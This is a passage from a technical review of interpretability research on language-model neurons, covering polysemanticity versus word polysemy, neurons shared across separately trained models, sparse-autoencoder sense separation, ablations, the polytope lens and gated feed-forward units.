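Gurnee and colleagues ran their main ablations on a different group of neurons, which seem to respond to a single context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Ablating a neuron means holding its activation at zero and measuring what changes. Ablating the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised its loss on French text by 8 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised that loss by only 0.2 percent. Loss on other kinds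 of text hardly changed in either model.

This shows that a single neuron can matter for a single context, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that later layers add up the three "social security" neurons as the researchers did. The sum shows that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, one could ablate all three neurons and check whether its predictions get worse after "social security" but not after "national security". A null result would be hard to interpret, since ablating single neurons for facts about people also had very little effect, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

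### Matched and unmatched neurons as models grow

The same probes showed that the effect of model size depended on the property. Larger Pythia models were more likely to have a single neuron for a programming language or a fact about a person, but they used about as many neurons for compound words as smaller models did. Larger models can also split a property among more neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

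Probes find only the properties that someone thought to label. Dravid and colleagues avoid this limitation by looking for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They run about 10 million tokens through two models and calculate the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each correlates most strongly with the other. When they scramble the text positions in one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remain, so the procedure itself produces few of the matches.

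One comparison used pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. At 70 million parameters, 1,535 of 12,288 neurons (12 percent) matched, and at 410 million, 5,178 of 98,304 (5 percent) did. Across several model families, up to about 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore brings 41 to 62 percent more matches, so matched neurons make up a smaller share of larger models.

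Dravid and colleagues estimate how selective each neuron is by comparing its write vector with the direction of every word in the vocabulary. They then compute the excess kurtosis of these scores, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few words score far above the rest. Average kurtosis rises with model size for matched neurons and stays near zero for unmatched ones. They interpret this as a split between a more monosemantic group and a polysemantic background.

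This measure covers a neuron's output, not the inputs that make it fire. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel could therefore score very well. The measure is closer to a test of whether a neuron is nameable, in the sense used earlier, than to a count of its meanings.

Dravid and colleagues also calculated the kurtosis of the neurons' own values before the activation function, and found much the same split. This measure has a different weakness. For a unit that is simply on or off, kurtosis depends only on how often it is on, so a unit with three unrelated triggers, each present on 0.1 percent of tokens and never together, scores the same as a unit with one trigger present on 0.3 percent. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies, which seems right.

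One experiment tests selectivity more directly. The researchers picked a matched and an unmatched neuron from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both of which activated most strongly on JavaScript code. They then ranked functions in six programming languages by each neuron's average activation and kept the top of each list, up to the total amount of JavaScript in the set. The matched neuron's list identified the JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98. The unmatched neuron's list scored 0.09, against 0.06 for a random selection, and that neuron was found to respond to web code in general, including PHP. The experiment covers only one pair of neurons, but both had received the same label based on their top examples.

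In Pythia-160M, ablating 2,672 matched neurons (7 percent of the model's total) damaged its predictions far more than ablating the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a budget, much as Scherlis and colleagues did for small networks. Rank the features by importance, with the r-th having importance proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Let s be how cleanly a feature stands out in its best neuron, measured as the variance it causes there divided by the variance from everything else. With N neurons and a constant κ, training then behaves as if it solved

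maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

The logarithm means that making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than polishing a clean one. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 beyond it

where the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β). Take β = 1.5 and a model with eight times as many neurons. The cutoff moves out by a factor of four, so there are about four times as many clean features in eight times as many neurons. Meanwhile 1 + s rises eightfold for a feature that was already inside the cutoff. Clean features thus become more numerous and cleaner while their share of the neurons halves, and the exponent of 0.67 is within the measured range.

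The share of unmatched neurons is not an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic. The theory assumes that polysemantic neurons rarely match because each model mixes its less important features in its own way, but two models might combine the same features that rarely occur together, which would give a polysemantic neuron a counterpart. A monosemantic neuron might also fail to match because the other model splits its feature in two. Still, nothing in these results suggests that larger models stop sharing neurons. In the Pythia comparison, the number of unmatched neurons grew from about 10,800 to about 93,100.

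### Same word or same meaning?

All of this evidence depends on someone deciding that two triggers are unrelated. Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026), examine one way that decision can be wrong. A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about both loans and rivers may be responding only to the word itself, but an analyst who sorts triggers by meaning will record two, a lender and a riverside, and conclude that the network has put two concepts into one neuron.

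Their design separates the word from its meaning by comparing pairs of contexts:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and "riverside" |

A neuron that detects the word "bank" fires on both members of each pair in the top row. A neuron for lending fires on both members of each pair in the left column. A neuron that represents both lending and riversides fires on both members of every pair, including "bank" and "riverside". This last neuron and the word detector both fire on the two uses of "bank", so that pair can't distinguish them, even though it is the sort of example that makes a neuron look polysemantic.

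Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words from text in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They chose two clearly different senses for each word, with about ten sentences per sense, and found usable synonyms for 251 of the words. For each pair of sentences, they used cosine similarity to compare the whole pattern of neuron activations at the word in question. Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

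They did this in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word with a different meaning gave more overlap than a different word with the same meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a version of LLaMA-2, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Of the pairs that activated the same neuron, roughly 57 percent shared only a word form. That figure applies only to words with several meanings, so the share of all apparent polysemanticity that comes from spelling may be different. Both averages are small, so the evidence is the consistent ordering, which also held for 20 nouns in modern Wikipedia text in the three models they tried.

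Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A token enters the model as the same vector whatever it means, so a neuron in an early layer receives nearly the same input. Ait Hou and Hwa calculate a ratio that is positive when a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. For GPT-2, the ratio was already 0.71 in the input vectors and only slightly higher, 0.74, in the first feed-forward block. It fell to 0.29 by the last layer. The model partly separates the senses, but a shared word still produces more overlap than a shared meaning in every layer.

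### Word senses in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to turn polysemantic activations into features with one meaning each. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 percent of the autoencoder features active on an ambiguous word blended its senses, firing for both and barely distinguishing them. Larger dictionaries of features didn't reduce the blending. In the first layer of GPT-2, the share was 32 percent with about 32,000 features and 33 percent with four times as many.

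"Blended" may not accurately describe all of these features. One feature did not distinguish between the two senses of 232 different words. It seems more likely to track something general that both senses share, such as a grammatical role or a position in the sentence, than to blend 464 meanings. A feature for nouns, for example, should fire on both senses of "bank". The range of 18 to 36 percent therefore probably overstates how many features blend separate meanings.

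In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of contexts that shared a word. In half the pairs the word had different meanings, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the most active autoencoder feature was the same in both contexts. Senses separated better in deeper layers, which fits the falling ratio in GPT-2. Larger dictionaries helped only up to a point. Newer autoencoder designs, which their developers had tuned to reproduce activations accurately with few features, did worse than the plain ReLU version. Because the researchers looked only at the most active feature, they could count a pair as separated even if several weaker features fired on both senses.

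### What happened when the researchers removed neurons

Comparing activations can't show which neurons the model uses to tell the senses apart, so Ait Hou and Hwa also ran ablations. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activation differed between the two senses by more than two standard deviations. In the four smaller models for which they report results by layer, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

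GPT-2 normally favoured words that fit the right sense 73 percent of the time. Ablating the few sense-selective neurons cut this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind ones cut it by less than 1. For "bank", ablating the neurons selective for the financial sense made sentences about finance harder to predict but did not affect predictions for sentences about rivers. Across ten words, the effect of ablating selective neurons was 5 to 72 times more specific to one sense than the effect of ablating blind ones. The absolute effects were small, under three points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error), as one would expect from ablating about 150 neurons out of thousands.

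In another test, they removed directions in activation space instead of whole neurons and found that word identity occupies a small part of that space. Removing 20 directions, or 0.7 percent of the dimensions in a GPT-2 layer, lowered the average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 reversed the ordering, so that a shared meaning produced more overlap than a shared word. Filtering out word identity also made it easier to use the activations to distinguish word senses, and it made edits to the model's stored facts more selective.

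The breakdown of the 20-direction result appears to contain a sign error. It lists same-word similarity as rising by 0.019 and same-meaning similarity as falling by 0.054, which would widen the gap between them, but the reported gap shrinks from 0.119 to 0.047. Reversing both signs makes the figures agree to within rounding. The main result still holds, but same-meaning similarity would then rise, so the paper's explanation of why it falls would no longer apply.

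### What remains of the superposition account

Given this result, a neuron that fires on two senses of one word is not good evidence that a network has compressed two concepts. Any measure of polysemanticity that relies on ambiguous words will count some word detectors as shared neurons.

The compound-word neurons are much harder to explain this way. As a control for single words, Gurnee and colleagues included near misses that contained the same words, and the neurons mostly ignored them. "Prime factors", "International Coven" and *Schönheit* share no word or meaning. They belong with "bank" and "riverside" in the bottom right of the table, where shared spelling can't explain why one neuron responds to both.

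A defender of superposition could add that word detectors make the shortage of neurons worse. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 3,072 neurons in each layer. If word forms count as features, a layer that tracked them all would have about 16 for every neuron, even before counting meanings. Calling the "bank" neuron a word detector reduces its meanings from two to one, but adds to the features the network may have to store. The defender could also object that the comparison favours the word over the meaning. Two uses of "bank" share the same token, whereas "bank" and "lender" are only rough synonyms, so imperfect matching of meanings may account for some of the difference between 0.117 and 0.076.

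The best counterargument is that triggers that look unrelated often turn out to be related. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the names of ice hockey players, the one they found seemed, on closer inspection, to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet more than half of its activations were on other text, mostly section titles. Perhaps "prime factors" and *Schönheit* also share some property that nobody has thought to look for. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, describes how this could happen even when a network has no shortage of capacity. Training text is full of correlations that people don't notice, and a network may use one neuron for two things that tend to occur together.

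But taken that far, the argument could explain away any list of triggers. It can be tested only if someone names the hidden property and predicts where the neuron will fire. Ait Hou and Hwa did this for word forms. Nobody seems to have done it for the compounds, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* accepts that hidden correlations don't account for the most obvious polysemantic neurons in language models. The lexical explanation is therefore convincing for ambiguous words, but shared neurons still explain the compounds better.

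The difference affects how to interpret a neuron on a particular input. If a neuron detects the word "bank", then its meaning in a passage about a river is still "the word 'bank'" and not "riverside". A reader who knows from the passage which sense applies can easily attribute that sense to the neuron when other neurons carry it. Replacing "bank" with "riverside" in the passage would help distinguish the two cases, since a neuron that stores both lending and riversides should keep firing and a word detector should stop.

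## Finding which meaning a neuron has on a given input

Swapping "bank" for "riverside" tests one guess about one neuron. To work out what many neurons mean on a given input, researchers need a rule for sorting inputs into contexts, ideally ones in which each neuron has a single meaning. They have tried sorting by the dataset an input comes from, how strongly the neuron fires, which other neurons are active, and which earlier neurons made it fire. More recent work treats each prediction as its own context and looks for the few units responsible for it.

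### Sorting by dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's last layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers, which the researchers called neurons. For a sample of these neurons, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in a dataset.

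The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular, so the lists for neuron 221 do not establish that it has a different meaning in each dataset. The researchers also made lists for random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in random proportions, and had two annotators judge each list. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the lists for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

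The patterns seem to come from how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often close neighbours with a shared subject. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space (a simple classifier could tell the four apart), so the cluster farthest out in a given direction differs from one dataset to another.

Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In a single dataset, chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron–word pairs, but the actual figure was 23 to 30 percent. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four,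 so a few directions probably do have a consistent meaning.

These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. Since one can rotate the residual stream without changing what a network does, there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. The result is a good reason to be wary of top-ten lists, but it is little evidence of how many meanings a feed-forward neuron has.

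### Sorting by how strongly the neuron fires

A neuron's own value can also serve as the context. In the small networks described earlier, many neurons fired strongly for one main feature and weakly for several others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests a version of this idea in a language model, on a task with six classes that the model initially got entirely right. For each class, the experimenters selected 30 percent of the neurons and masked them (switched them off) in two ways. They either masked the neurons completely or masked them only when their activations fell in the range linked to that class. The average changes across the six classes were:

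| | Whole neuron masked | Only the range masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chosen class | −85 points | −82 points |
| Accuracy on the other classes | −33 points | −27 points |
| Perplexity (prediction error) | +3.2 | +0.7 |

Masking only the range did nearly as much damage to the chosen class as masking the whole neuron, and much less to the model's general predictions. Much of the neurons' effect on other predictions must therefore come from activations outside that range. However, the other classes still lost 27 points, so the ranges for different classes probably overlap a good deal. Masking a range also changes the network less often than masking the whole neuron, which would reduce the side effects even if the range had no special meaning. A fairer comparison would mask a random range that contained the same share of activations.

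This rule works better the farther apart the ranges are, and it is no use for a crisp unit. Suppose a neuron has two equally common meanings, and the activations for each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, a cut halfway between them identifies the right meaning 98 percent of the time. If they are one standard deviation apart, it does so 69 percent of the time.

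The sign of a neuron's activation is sometimes enough to tell which meaning it has. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream together, and the product can be negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's write, so the neuron promotes the words it would otherwise suppress. Oskin found that 48 percent of the units behind predictions in Llama-3.2-1B, and 47 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, were negative. Oskin then amplified individual units and checked whether the words their write vectors favoured rose more than those favoured by other units. They did in 52 and 57 percent of the edits when the sign was ignored, which is close to chance, and in 96 and 97 percent when it was included. This result follows largely from the arithmetic, but an interpreter who ignores the sign will misread nearly half of these units.

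### Sorting by which neurons are on

Black and colleagues' polytope lens, set out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), uses the on-or-off states of many neurons as the context. It starts from an exact fact about networks with ReLU neurons. Take one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), y = Vh + c

For a particular input x, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by D then does the same thing as the ReLU:

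y = VD(Wx + b) + c = (VDW)x + (VDb + c)

As long as the same neurons stay on, D doesn't change, so the output is a fixed matrix times the input, plus a fixed vector. This is called an affine map. The next layer therefore receives an affine function of x, and the same argument applies to it. So a network of any depth computes a single affine map for all inputs that switch on the same neurons.

These inputs also form a convex polytope, a connected region with flat sides. Neuron i is on when wᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive, so the boundary between on and off is flat. Fixing the state of every neuron leaves only the inputs on the matching side of every boundary. Boundaries from deeper layers are also flat within the region, because the inputs to those layers are affine functions of x there. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this for any activation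 function made of straight pieces. A network of N neurons with k pieces each has at most kᴺ such regions.

An invented neuron for cats and cars shows how its meaning can change between regions. Suppose an earlier neuron p detects cat ears along direction u, another neuron q detects headlights along direction v, and a later neuron a adds them:

p = ReLU(u · x − 1), q = ReLU(v · x − 1), a = ReLU(p + q)

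Where only p is on, a equals u · x − 1, so cat ears affect it and headlights don't. Where only q is on, a equals v · x − 1, so headlights affect it and cat ears don't. The direction a responds to therefore depends on the region, even though the formula for a stays the same.

The polytope lens predicts that a direction with several meanings will overlap with several regions that have one meaning each, and that boundaries between regions will reflect boundaries between meanings. It also predicts that the regions will show when a direction has left the range of activations in which it means anything. To test these predictions, Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries along paths between the activations caused by different images, and while scaling activation vectors up and down. They also examined clusters of text in GPT-2. Density is an indirect measure of a change in meaning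 because a path can cross many boundaries that each alter the affine map only slightly.

There are also too many regions to interpret one at a time. A single layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁷² on-or-off patterns, a number with 925 digits. Many of these patterns can't occur, but two different passages would still seldom produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore have to group similar regions, and the mathematics doesn't determine how coarse the groups should be.

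In most transformers, the regions are only approximate. GELU bends smoothly, so a neuron has no exact point at which it switches on. GELU also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, reaching its lowest point at about −0.75. In Oskin's baseline model, 63 percent of the inputs to GELU were below that point, where the output falls as the input rises. Attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input, so the result isn't affine even if every neuron keeps the same state. The rescaling of the residual stream before each block isn't affine either.

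Freezing these multipliers at their current values still gives a linear version of the network for a single input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for the attention weights, the rescaling and the neurons' activation functions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One backward pass through the frozen network then estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output. They use the frozen network only to choose neurons, then test those neurons in the original model.

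### Sorting by what made the neuron fire

In the cat-and-car example, an observer only needs to know whether p or q drove the neuron. *PURE* (2024) applies this idea to image models. For each of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, the method works backwards to score how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributed. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group inputs with similar sets of scores, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". In one example, this split a neuron that responded to both dogs and mazes into a "hairy dog" neuron and a "maze" neuron.

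This method uses less information than the polytope lens because it considers only the pathways into one neuron. It also explains why the neuron fired, which a dataset label doesn't. But pathways and meanings need not match one to one. A neuron for French text might respond to accents through one pathway and to common French words through another, and the method would split that single meaning in two. It would also group together two meanings that reach the neuron through the same pathway. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the neuron has only one meaning.

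### The few units behind one prediction

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin asks which units matter for a single prediction. A token's final score is a sum of contributions from individual units, plus a part that comes straight from the input vectors. Each unit contributes

a × (c · t)

where a is the unit's activation, c is its write vector and t is the direction that raises the token's score, adjusted for the final rescaling. The baseline model has 46,080 units, counting both feed-forward neurons and attention value channels. Many contributions are negative, and most of the total cancels out. Adding the contributions from the largest down, the median prediction reaches 90 percent of the net total after 53 units. Ignoring the signs raises this to 23,971, which may explain why earlier counts were so large.

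A large contribution doesn't prove that a prediction depends on a unit, so Oskin also ran ablations. In one test, Oskin searched for the smallest set of units that could still produce the same token. For each set tried, Oskin set to zero every other unit at the position where the model makes its prediction and let the remaining units recompute their values. Oskin sampled 150 predictions, setting aside the 12 percent for which the current token was enough without any units. Oskin found such a set for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight units. Eight random units never produced the same token, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7 percent of the time.

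This doesn't show that eight units can run the whole model, because the network worked normally at every other position and the attention channels in the set could draw on everything computed there. The search also used the known answer to decide which units to keep. The set isn't unique, either. When Oskin started the search from random units instead, about a fifth of the resulting sets shared no units with the original ones.

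The sets depend heavily on context, and their units don't simply stand for a particular output wherever they are active. When Oskin moved the sets to positions in other texts where the model would normally predict a different token, only 7 percent still produced their original token, and 89 percent produced neither that token nor the one expected in the new context.

Across twelve models trained by other groups, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the median set size ranged from two to sixteen units. The median was two for both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 sampled predictions for Qwen2.5 7B, and those may have been the easier cases.

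Some predictions in Gemma-3 1B depended on a single unit, so Oskin could use a simpler test, moving the unit to other positions where the model should predict the same token. A unit that produced a full stop worked in eight of twelve new positions, and units for "in", "and" and "a" worked in nine of ten. Two units that produced commas never worked elsewhere. They may represent something like "this particular word takes a comma", but Oskin notes that two units are only anecdotal evidence.

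### Tracing a question about Dallas

Arora and colleagues also found that small groups of neurons can account for a model's behaviour. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They kept a group of feed-forward neurons, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of this gap, and replacing only those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder features did about equally well for the same number of units.

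Earlier studies had suggested that neurons were much worse than autoencoder features for this purpose, partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of the neurons' activations. In Arora and colleagues' tests, the output coordinates required groups about 100 times larger than the activations did. This would be expected if training partly aligns features with individual neurons, because each output coordinate mixes contributions from many neurons.

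The figure of 200 isn't directly comparable with Oskin's eight. The 200 covers a whole family of sentences, with a neuron counted separately at each token position and attention left intact. Oskin's figure covers one prediction at one position and includes attention channels.

Arora and colleagues then traced how a chat-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 important neurons the method found, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model give the capital of another state. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the top answer.

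The labels in this example are local meanings. According to automatic descriptions, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Such neurons may well help the model recognise Dallas or say Austin here, but the researchers chose the labels knowing both the question and the answer. They also based the six groups on an earlier study of the same task in a different model.

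One neuron from the "say a capital" group was tested more thoroughly, on 50 questions about state capitals. Changing its strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is much better evidence than the labels, because the neuron had the predicted effect on questions other than the one about Dallas.

### Reading what drives a unit from its weights

Tracing identifies the units that matter on one input, but not what usually makes them fire. To find that out, Oskin placed each of 512 common tokens at the same position in several texts and averaged the vectors that reached each layer. Comparing a unit's read vector with these averages predicts which tokens activate it most strongly, and measuring its activation in a separate set of texts tests the prediction.

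For a unit's eight strongest drivers, the agreement was 58.9 percent after correcting for chance:

corrected agreement = (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two random lists of eight would overlap by only 8/512, or 1.6 percent. A corrected score of 58.9 percent means the weights identify about 4.8 of the eight drivers on average. Comparing the read vector directly with the vocabulary gives only 7 percent agreement, because the middle layers represent tokens differently from how the vocabulary does.

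Longer lists are less accurate, and for the top 256 tokens the weights do worse than chance. GELU seems to be responsible, because most of its inputs lie in the range where a larger input gives a smaller output, which reverses the order predicted by the weights. Attention value channels have no activation function in the baseline, and their agreement rises slightly as the list grows. Sigmoid units also avoid the problem, as do the two-operand units in Oskin's set-operator model.

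Knowing a unit's drivers doesn't necessarily reveal what they have in common. Among the top 40 drivers of a typical unit, about 11 formed a group with similar vocabulary vectors, and these accounted for 28 percent of the unit's response. The other 72 percent came from tokens that didn't form such a group. Oskin therefore says that about three quarters of what drives a unit has no name in the vocabulary, meaning that the tokens are ordinary words or parts of words but their vocabulary vectors don't show what connects them. The responses were fairly consistent across separate sets of texts, so they weren't just noise.

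Vocabulary vectors group words poorly by grammatical role, so some of these tokens may still be related. To look for such groups, Oskin sorted each unit's drivers by where the signal came from: the input itself, one or two layers earlier, three to five layers earlier, or six or more. This is similar to *PURE*'s approach, but groups sources by distance. In one unit, the signals from one or two layers earlier came mostly from verbs such as "can", "may", "could" and "should". Those from three to five layers earlier included "does", "did", "where" and "which". Across units, a classifier trained on half of the tokens predicted the source of the other half better than a shuffled control did.

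The typical unit had four such groups, which was the maximum possible because Oskin used four distance bands, so the count doesn't mean that the unit had four meanings. The evidence for the sources is statistically consistent but weak. When the method compares a token that drives a unit but isn't in the recognisable group with a token from the rest of the pool, it ranks the driving token higher 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Deleting 24 earlier units at a time also supported the method, by a small margin, over the explanation that the earlier units merely respond to the same inputs.

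Oskin suggests that a unit works like a rule that writes a particular vector whenever the input meets any condition on a list. The conditions don't need to resemble one another. This is a good description of a unit that fires clearly but has several meanings.

Oskin also argues that superposition doesn't explain units' responses to tokens outside the recognisable group. On this argument, if interference caused these responses, different units would share them, and a small set of directions fitted to all units should explain them better than responses to tokens inside the group. Instead, 32 directions explained 55 percent of the responses outside the group and 68 percent of those inside it. This makes interference along a few shared directions unlikely. Ordinary superposition remains a possible explanation, because interference among thousands of features could be spread across hundreds of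 directions, which a fit with 32 would miss.

### Why badly trained models can look more readable

Oskin trained the baseline eight times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs reached similar quality and three did noticeably worse. The worse models all scored higher for readability:

| | Five good runs | Three poor runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0–19.7 | 21.6–39.5 |
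| Agreement on a unit's top eight drivers | 34–38% | 41–49% |
| Independent directions in the early layers | 98–107 | 30–46 |

These agreement scores are lower than 58.9 percent because they reward tokens that drive a unit consistently across texts, even if those tokens don't produce its largest average activation.

The last row counts roughly how many independent ways the vectors for different tokens vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's main directions, the count is

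(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten directions. Its maximum here is 768, but in two of the poor runs it fell to 1.1 and 2.2 in a single layer.

An extreme case shows why this raises the score. Suppose every token's vector in a layer is a number s times the same direction v. A unit with read vector w then receives s × (w · v), so every unit ranks the tokens either by s or in the reverse order. These rankings are easy to predict from the weights because thousands of units share only two of them.

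Loss of variety isn't the whole explanation. When Oskin trained the model with sigmoid units, one poor run scored higher than every good run even though its early layers had kept a healthy number of directions. Oskin has no explanation for this. A readability score needs to come with a measure of the model's quality and a check that different units respond to different things.

### Can any unit be made to look monosemantic?

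A sceptic could say that local meanings are trivial. If each input is its own context, every unit has exactly one meaning in each context, because there is only one input to explain. Coarser contexts can create the same illusion to a lesser degree.

Suppose a unit fires on inputs of ten unrelated kinds, all equally common. Someone sorts a sample of these inputs into contexts at random and labels each context with its commonest kind. On average, the labels would perform as follows:

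| Inputs per context | Sample inputs that match the label | New inputs that match the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

As the contexts get smaller, the unit looks more monosemantic, even though the sorting is meaningless. The objection is therefore right about any method that judges contexts only by how coherent their inputs look, including the top-ten lists for BERT, where random directions did as well as neurons.

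If a unit really means different things in different contexts, labels chosen for those contexts on one set of texts should work on another. A researcher could fix the contexts and labels in advance, then predict where the unit will and won't fire in unseen text. They should run the same test on a random direction, since some contexts may make any direction look predictable. If the labels predict the unit's firing much better than the random direction's activity, they describe something about the unit and not just how someone sorted the examples.

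There should also be few contexts compared with the number of inputs they explain. Three topics that account for thousands of firings are a useful summary, but a set with a separate context for every firing is not. The explanation is more convincing if the same contexts work for many units, because it is easier to find contexts that seem to explain one unit well than contexts that do so for a whole layer. The exact regions of the polytope lens are much too fine by this standard, so any useful explanation has to come from how researchers group them.

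Finally, a neuron's meaning on a given input should make a difference to what the network does. The earlier ablations for "bank" are a good example, because they affected predictions for only one of the word's senses. The neuron that promotes "John" is a less clear case, because its output favours the same word for both kinds of trigger. Describing the two contexts helps explain when this neuron fires, but may add little to explaining what it does.

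The "say a capital" neuron comes close to meeting all three standards. It needed only one context, its role carried over to other questions, and changing its strength altered the answers. But the 50 questions all had the same form, so the experiment shows only that the neuron has a consistent role in one context. Showing that this meaning is local would require finding another kind of text where the same neuron does something different, and predicting its effect there too.

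## Units that combine two inputs, and how their crispness is measured

The "say a capital" neuron, like every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1, multiplies two readings of the residual stream. The quantities a unit combines in this way are its operands. Each operand may respond to one kind of input or to several, so the inputs that make the neuron fire can look unrelated because of either operand or because of how the neuron combines them.

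### How a gated neuron works

A gated neuron has two read vectors, g and u, and one write vector, c. With x for the residual stream (rescaled to a standard size):

activation: a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

write: a × c

SiLU(z) is z multiplied by σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to about −0.28. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes this type of gate as the default in modern feed-forward layers. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use it, while Gemma models replace SiLU with GELU.

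The signs of the two readings determine what the neuron does with its write vector:

| Gate reading g · x | Other reading u · x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | adds c |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | subtracts c |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | weakly subtracts c |
| −2 | −2 | 0.48 | weakly adds c |

A strongly negative gate reading, such as −10, switches the neuron off almost completely. The weak effects in the last two rows may still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that removing the negative gate readings of about 1 percent of neurons disproportionately damaged models' grammar.

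### What the two readings have in common

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the three vectors of every feed-forward neuron in 12 models. They counted two vectors as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had a write vector similar to one or both of their own read vectors, and in some early-middle layers, half did. In more than 80 percent of these neurons, the write vector pointed roughly the same way as u, while g pointed in a different direction. Such a neuron strengthens whatever u detects, but only when the gate is open. In the last few layers of all 12 models, the write vector tended to oppose u.

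The two read vectors of most neurons were nearly perpendicular, yet in several of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely, both seemed to check for the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third: (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to (1, 1). Checking twice also makes a neuron more selective, since each reading is positive on half of the plane but both are positive on only a quarter of it. One neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, promotes "well" when both readings indicate that "well" is a likely next word, and its strongest activation in the sample was on "Oh".

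The angle between the operands is poor evidence about their meanings, because even two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Someone therefore has to interpret each operand separately.

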